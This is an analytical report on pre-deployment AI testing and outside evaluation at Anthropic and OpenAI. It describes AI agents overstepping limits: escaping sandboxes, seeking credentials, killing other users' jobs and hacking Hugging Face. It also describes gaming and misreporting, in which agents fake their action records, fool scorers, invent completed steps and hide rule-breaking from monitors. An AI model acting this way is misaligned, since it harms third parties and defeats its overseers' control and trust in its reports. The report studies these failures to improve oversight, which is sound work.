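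Trade secrets are a weaker reason to limit tests run through an interface, because such tests reveal little about how a company trained its model. They matter more when an evaluator sees raw reasoning, internal test results or incident reports. METR accepts that a developer may check a report for such details, and METR would probably learn less if developers couldn't do so. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a general tension in which evaluators need enough access to the system and its context, but developers of proprietary models have reasons to withhold both. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model on them.

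Expertise and equipment are also scarce. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. It judged that few outsiders could run such an experiment, so it asked evaluators to review its methods instead. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had set a narrow scope for the review and had to approve METR's account of it. But it changed its final experiments in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Apollo received no comparable reply on Claude Opus 4, though such a reply would take a developer very little effort.

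These reasons justify vetting evaluators, securing the connection and removing secrets from a report, but not a power to block a conclusion about risk, since a company can protect a technical detail without deciding what the evaluator concludes about it. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the results. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets the same condition on payment and also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. OpenAI's published contract terms from 2025 do not give evaluators full editorial control.

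Editorial control would still not bring the evaluators in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

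## Claude Mythos Preview: a 24-hour test before staff could use the model

In February 2026 Anthropic added a test that took place before its own staff could use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an agent. This was an earlier stage than the tests Apollo Research and METR had taken part in. The model was a bigger jump in ability than most of Anthropic's earlier releases. A team had 24 hours to look for signs that it might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. They found no reason to hold it back, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had started using it.

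Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from the system card that Anthropic published on April 7. Companies rarely describe their own mistakes in this much detail, and the admissions are credible because they don't make Anthropic look good. But the card's account of the test doesn't name anyone or mention any disagreement.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Staff could use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes in "auto mode", where software screens the agent's commands so that a person doesn't have to approve each one. Claude Code can edit code and start jobs on the company's computers, so its mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's.

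Early results from training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic worried that if the model was misaligned, it could damage internal infrastructure, so it blocked the model from the company's agent tools until an alignment review was complete. Only a small testing group had access in the meantime. The review went beyond METR's minimum for internal use because it also checked how the model would tend to behave.

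### A dozen assessments in one day

The team came from alignment, security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model's network. It ran roughly a dozen light assessments at the same time. One was a larger version of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the user, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The team also ran the audit while suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, in case the model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested.

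Other assessments measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. Monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they have less evidence of its plans if it can plan without writing. The team also gave the model a week of real staff requests to coding agents, and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the root cryptographic keys, which much of a company's security depends on.

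The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable aims of its own that it pursued across situations.

Some results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do considerably more reasoning without writing any of it down. It sometimes invented steps that it claimed to have completed, and it knowingly submitted wrong proofs for difficult math problems.

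The team combined everything into a single recommendation to proceed. Research leadership reviewed it, and Anthropic lifted the block. Internal use began on February 24, which is also the date Anthropic gives for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The most capable model in the company's latest Risk Report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview only in April, after six weeks of internal use.

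A single recommendation is easy to act on, but it can leave out a minority view, as Thiokol's final fax to NASA did. Anthropic does not say whether the research leaders saw any raw results, or whether anyone on the team wanted more time.

### Who took part and who did not

Anthropic's account of the 24-hour test mentions the small testing group, the specialists and research leadership. It does not mention outside evaluators, government officials, directors, investors or members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It describes no role for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, even though the Responsible Scaling Officer later had to determine how the model changed Anthropic's published risk assessment. It also leaves out the engineers and product staff who would soon use the model every day, unless some of them belonged to the testing group.

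Outsiders tested Mythos Preview at other points. When external evaluators gave the model a record in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. The evaluation company Andon Labs found that early versions competed more aggressively than older Claude models when told to pursue a single goal. METR did not gain inside access to Anthropic until later.

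An outside evaluator probably would not have caught what the team missed in February. Partners who tried the model on a small scale, some of them with early versions, also reported no serious alignment incidents. An outsider would have been more useful for questioning whether one day of testing was enough, because the people who reviewed the recommendation ran the company's research and had an obvious use for a better research assistant.

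### What happened once staff used it

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved versions of the model that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. The model usually ignored a limit in order to finish a task. For example, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. It also published internal code on a public website against a user's wishes and looked for login credentials that nobody had given it.

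The best-known incident occurred in a behavioural test of a version already in internal use. A simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. The computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and the model never showed that it could reach them.

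In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, the model broke a rule and seemed to deliberately try to hide it. Once, after getting the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, it reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. Interpretability tools showed internal activity associated with concealment during such episodes.

Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to complete tasks and did not come from a hidden aim. If so, the team's main finding in February was correct. The team was also right about the threats it examined most directly, since nobody has reported that the model tried to steal its weights. But Anthropic had arranged the test to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, and shutting down other researchers' jobs did minor damage of that kind. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it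 first let staff use the model.

Training had given some warning. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would make its task easier. It succeeded in about 0.01%, using the same technique as in the later escape. These figures cover much of the training process, so the team may have had only part of the evidence in February. Anthropic says its monitoring had shown loosely similar behaviour, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The miss was therefore partly a failure to interpret evidence that already existed.

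### Why one day was not enough

Anthropic later concluded that the test had not put enough pressure on the model in long working sessions, which had been its main concern. The automated audit is poorly suited to such sessions because the AI model that plays the user also has to make up the files, error messages and replies that the tested model sees, and it struggles to keep a very long session convincing.

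The worst behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need at least 1.5 million responses for the same chance of seeing it. The audit that Anthropic reported in April used 2,300 sessions per model. That comparison is rough, because a session can contain many responses and the audit deliberately uses provocative situations. Still, the team needed many more trials and a more realistic way to run them, and adding a few experts to the testing group would hardly have changed the odds.

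Admitting only a few testers limits the harm a dangerous model can do, but Anthropic noted that it also limits the variety of tasks the model encounters. The choice of people mattered more for this problem, because staff across a company use different tools, give unclear instructions and forget to set permissions. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access its task required, or when a fault or outage blocked it. Alignment specialists might not think to test what an agent does when the company's chat system rejects its password.

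The week of real requests was a sensible attempt to get this variety without admitting more people. But staff had written those requests for earlier models, so the requests could not fully show how they would use a better one. Staff later used Mythos Preview more broadly, often giving it more access and checking on it less.

The engineers who run Anthropic's computing systems could have reduced this problem without access to the model. They could have listed the usual ways an agent gets stuck, and the testers could have built those situations into the trials. The risk depends at least as much on what the model can reach as on how many people use it. Fifty employees using it on isolated copies of the company's code might create less risk than five using it on the live systems.

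Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In its April audit, it could give the model real tools on isolated computers, copies of internal code, and the start of real sessions in which a model later misbehaved. Copying real sessions makes the test more realistic, but also biases it towards faults Anthropic already knows about. The company acknowledges that a new model would look safer than it was if it behaved just as badly but in different situations.

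The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Anthropic chose the limit but does not explain why it allowed one day instead of a week. The team may have lost some of the day to technical trouble, because Anthropic's later review recommended rehearsing the assessments on an earlier snapshot. OpenAI's testers had held such rehearsals before GPT-4o in 2024. More time would have allowed more and longer sessions. Giving someone the authority to extend the test would probably have helped less, because the results looked good and there would have been little reason to use it.

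Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They say developers should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures, and repeated decisions about whether to continue. They also point out that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes good results in such tests less reassuring.

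The case supports them, since monitored use revealed what the test had missed. But much of Anthropic's monitoring examined the model's work afterwards. That is enough for a cancelled job, which a researcher can run again, but not for a secret that the model has already published. Deployment in stages is the stronger part of their proposal because it also eases the conflict between keeping the group of users small and seeing the model used in varied ways. Anthropic went from a small group to widespread use after one day. A developer could instead begin with a few testers, add people from other departments while the model works only on isolated systems, and allow access to live systems last.

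Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors created significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for much more capable ones. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for its previous models.

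### The decision to restrict release

In April, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The main reason was that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. The restricted release gave the partners time to find and repair flaws before attackers could get the same help from the model.

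Mythos Preview reliably exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited only twice in several hundred attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's protections. In outside tests, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It failed to complete another simulation, of an industrial system, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

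Anthropic writes that "we" made the decision and names no person or committee. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so under that policy the decision was at the company's discretion.

Anthropic did not restrict the model mainly because of the incidents inside the company. It thought the risk from the model's behaviour was manageable and worth accepting for the model's value in defence. But it urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

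The restriction also did little about the risk inside Anthropic, where staff were using the model widely for research, training and security. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, so limits on access could not rule them out. The company had spent one day examining the model's alignment before allowing this internal use, and then had about six weeks to study the model before deciding what outsiders could do with it. Caution about release made sense because outsiders could do great harm with a hacking tool, but under METR's argument about internal risk, similar care would be needed before staff began using the model.

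By June, Anthropic had found a way to release a similarly capable model more widely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights, but Fable 5 has filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same division in November, when organisations could apply for the less restricted version.

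### Whether Anthropic repeated the test

Anthropic said in April that the test had been worth doing and that the company would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more evaluations inside its real agent tools. There is only indirect evidence that it did. The June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has no section on a 24-hour test, but describes testing throughout the later stages of training, followed by substantial internal use under monitoring. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5, does include a section on the company's "pre-internal-deployment review process", so some version of the test had probably become routine.

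There is less evidence for Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card section by section and has headings for pilot use and sandbox escapes, but none for a test before internal use. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card, so he might have skipped a step that had become standard.

Internal use has continued to reveal the kind of behaviour that the first test missed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In one case, Mythos 5 bypassed a block on its network access after writing in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. In September, Anthropic also reported rare cases with Mythos 5.1. The company still rated the risk from misalignment as very low in June, but by November its rating was "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the November rating.

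## The OpenAI tests that reached Hugging Face: warnings that did not stop the work

Anthropic let a small team examine Claude Mythos Preview for a day before other staff could use it as an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI ran hacking tests on tens of thousands of AI agents at once, and did not realise until July 20 that some of them had broken into another company nine days earlier. People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but each time the work continued or soon restarted.

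The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities METR had been unable to measure reliably in June. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around these controls by exploiting unknown flaws in a shared software service, which they also used as a message board. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of parts of its production systems and copied four private collections of code.

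### Who noticed what

Nearly all the public information about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Who noticed what | What they did | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No known action | Which team it was and whom it told |
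| June 27 | Security responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Their reasons, and who made the decision |
| July 5–7 | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had seized administrator control of the service | Rebuilt the service; testing resumed on July 7 | Who approved the restart |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Whether anyone at OpenAI suspected its own tests |
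| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later | Why it took that long |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and disclosed its role the next day | When executives and directors first heard |

### The warnings in May and June

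OpenAI's technical report has one sentence on what the internal team saw in May. The report does not state whether the team had the authority to stop the training runs in which agents were behaving this way. An agent that reaches the internet against its developer's wishes has defeated the containment, whatever it is trying to download. The behaviour may still have looked trivial, because in the first message on the board, two weeks earlier, an agent had only asked others for a missing file.

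The June warning is harder to excuse because the responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. If OpenAI had stopped the run then, it would have had two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have carried on because ExploitGym asks models to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, but OpenAI does not identify that person or confirm that anyone reviewed the advice.

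OpenAI judges these events slightly differently in two documents published the same day. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### The restart on July 7

Late on July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. The responders who investigated shut down the compromised system, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

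The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation, and another team had seen it in May. Like the NASA officials who never heard of Thiokol's objection, the leaders handling the outage lacked information their colleagues had.

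This probably affected the decision to restart. Security staff who find an intruder normally look for the hole and close it, and it is then reasonable to resume work. Someone who also knew that agents in different runs had repeatedly looked for ways around their restrictions in May and June would have had reason to expect them to keep trying. By July 8, a day after testing resumed, agents had found a new route to the internet and rebuilt the board by a different method.

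### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a notice on July 16, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not identify the model. The next day, OpenAI made the kind of enquiry any customer might make.

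An alert about its own network finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. OpenAI is now building software to let responders halt a whole class of tests at once, so they may have had no quick way to do that on July 19.

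On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert did come on July 19, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack and announced it. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would have found it harder to learn what its agents had done outside its own systems.

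Executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee appear in OpenAI's account only after this discovery. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model. The same day, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI said it would take the matter to the committee and to its Safety Advisory Group after finishing its review. The people formally responsible for such decisions therefore seem to have had no part in the three earlier ones.

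### What an empty room means

A test can be unattended even when many people are responsible for it. OpenAI's researchers launched ExploitGym, and the company's security staff were on call for alerts, but the published accounts don't describe anyone whose job was to follow what the agents were doing while they worked. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

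OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, as tests of hacking ability usually require. It also ran the tests without monitoring the models' written reasoning, even though monitoring would not have changed their scores. OpenAI already used such monitors on many large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. It later estimated that the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

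The evidence was often in plain English. One agent reasoned that the board showed "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. Another noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Anyone reading either passage would have known something was wrong.

No person could have read everything, though. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute, and their reasoning was far longer. To supervise a test at this scale, a lab needs software that reads all of it and can wake someone who understands the test and is allowed to stop it. More staff on duty would have helped only if the software had shown them where to look.

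People could also have done more before the tests began. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Removing every unsolved task would have made the benchmark less useful for measuring a stronger model, but someone could have limited the time agents spent on those tasks.

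Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Six days of outside investigation

At the end of July, OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, as outside investigators. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents.

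The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to deceive software and showed little interest in people, but a human reviewer would have relied on the same records.

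The investigators' first visit was planned to last two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They did not get most of the transcripts until the third visit, and Greenblatt said the larger set greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

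OpenAI limited the investigators to seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI's terms also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. As a result, no one has published an independent check of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June or why the tests resumed in July. OpenAI says that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

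The three investigators also had far too much material to analyse by themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that they warned that relying on the model could weaken the investigation.

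Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

The investigators accept much of this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of it. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access. A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the companies. But the three defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment apart from the credits, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without their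 disclosing it. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Their defence is convincing about the agents, because outsiders now know much more about the agents' motives than OpenAI's first statement told them, including some facts that contradict it. The defence does not answer the criticism of the scope, because more days with the same seven questions would still have left out the staff. According to The Decoder, METR has separately proposed that companies log such incidents and submit the most serious to independent investigation. For this incident, the missing information may come from the authorities instead. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, other states have told it to preserve internal documents, and European regulators are making their own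 enquiries.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour and trigger the 30-minute rule for pausing work. The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers, and apparently OpenAI's responders in June, had to make a case for stopping. If the June alert had counted as severe, the new rule would have required OpenAI's responders to pause the run, because they had already established that the activity was real. However, in August OpenAI was still working out which behaviours belonged at each severity level.

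OpenAI's plans for incident response address the failure of communication more directly. The company promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. These are the right issues to settle, but the August reports do not name the roles that will hold those powers. Coordination may also have become harder, because OpenAI had recently reorganised its preparedness work by subject. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

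On September 28, Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that OpenAI had paused training for a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. The new controls had not contained the agents, but OpenAI did pause the work.

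## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three investigators' six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were an early example of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its staff, documents and systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard for that access at what a company gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Most of the paper's authors work at GovAI, which studies AI policy.

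They argue that the danger from a model inside a company depends on its surroundings, such as the permissions staff give it, which of its actions are monitored, and what happens after an alert. A developer could build a copy of these systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the real ones change constantly and nobody outside could check that the copy was accurate. Working on site can also be more secure, because the developer does not have to send passwords for sensitive models over the internet. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

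### From one tester in March to pledges in September

The first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026, after an Anthropic employee proposed it. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic received a 26-page report. According to METR (2026), only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published more of the findings in May.

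A larger exercise at about the same time covered four companies in less depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong countermeasures. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

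The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without readers knowing. METR disclosed that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway, but METR linked these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. Outsiders had suspected for years that evaluators faced this kind of pressure.

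The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic and OpenAI to publicly promise embedded evaluation, which until then had been an experiment. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. On September 12 Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

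### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on September 18. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Accenture would test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. SecureBio, which had already tested OpenAI's models for biological risk, was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

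Anthropic gives METR generous terms. *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to alignment colleagues. It gave up any right to veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

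METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, was its first major report under its new access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories Sizov describes. METR appears to have been open about all of this. The report begins with a notice about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

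Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do the same and could worsen the risk METR was assessing. But removing the information leaves readers with little to check METR's judgement against. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and prompted calls for regulation.

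### Apollo Research at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The most detailed terms available are those for Apollo and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert control over themselves or their successors.

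Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo is to assess:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and snapshots, some of them unreleased, along with relevant training data, test results, records of training changes, and behaviour its monitors had flagged. It also promised computing power for Apollo's own tests and access to researchers who could explain the material.

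OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of staff in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for logs that show the gap and publish those findings, subject to redaction. Without such logs, it would have to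 ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

There is a fair case for the attestation rule, because an engineer can be wrong about a system someone else runs, and a published rumour would be hard to correct. The rule about first contact is harder to defend. An employee worried about a manager's decision would have to tell the company before telling Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

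Employees have another reason to be careful. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and the researchers deny the accusation. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and an agreement with METR does not entitle every employee to decide what METR should see. But if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, even the people on an approved list may say less than they know. A clear written rule on what employees may discuss would protect both them and OpenAI.

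By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI may have meant only the first stage, although Meinke's phrase was "full scope". If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about the first of its four claims and almost nothing about internal use. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

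### The terms compared

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out most of the pilot's terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
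| Access | Internal tools roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Team size | Six | Six | Not stated |
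| Who sets the questions | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims in OpenAI's announcement; scope now in dispute | Agreed focus on alignment tests; OpenAI decides on any extra access |
| Redaction | Narrow categories in the October terms; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
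| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Approved list; publication needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No term listed |
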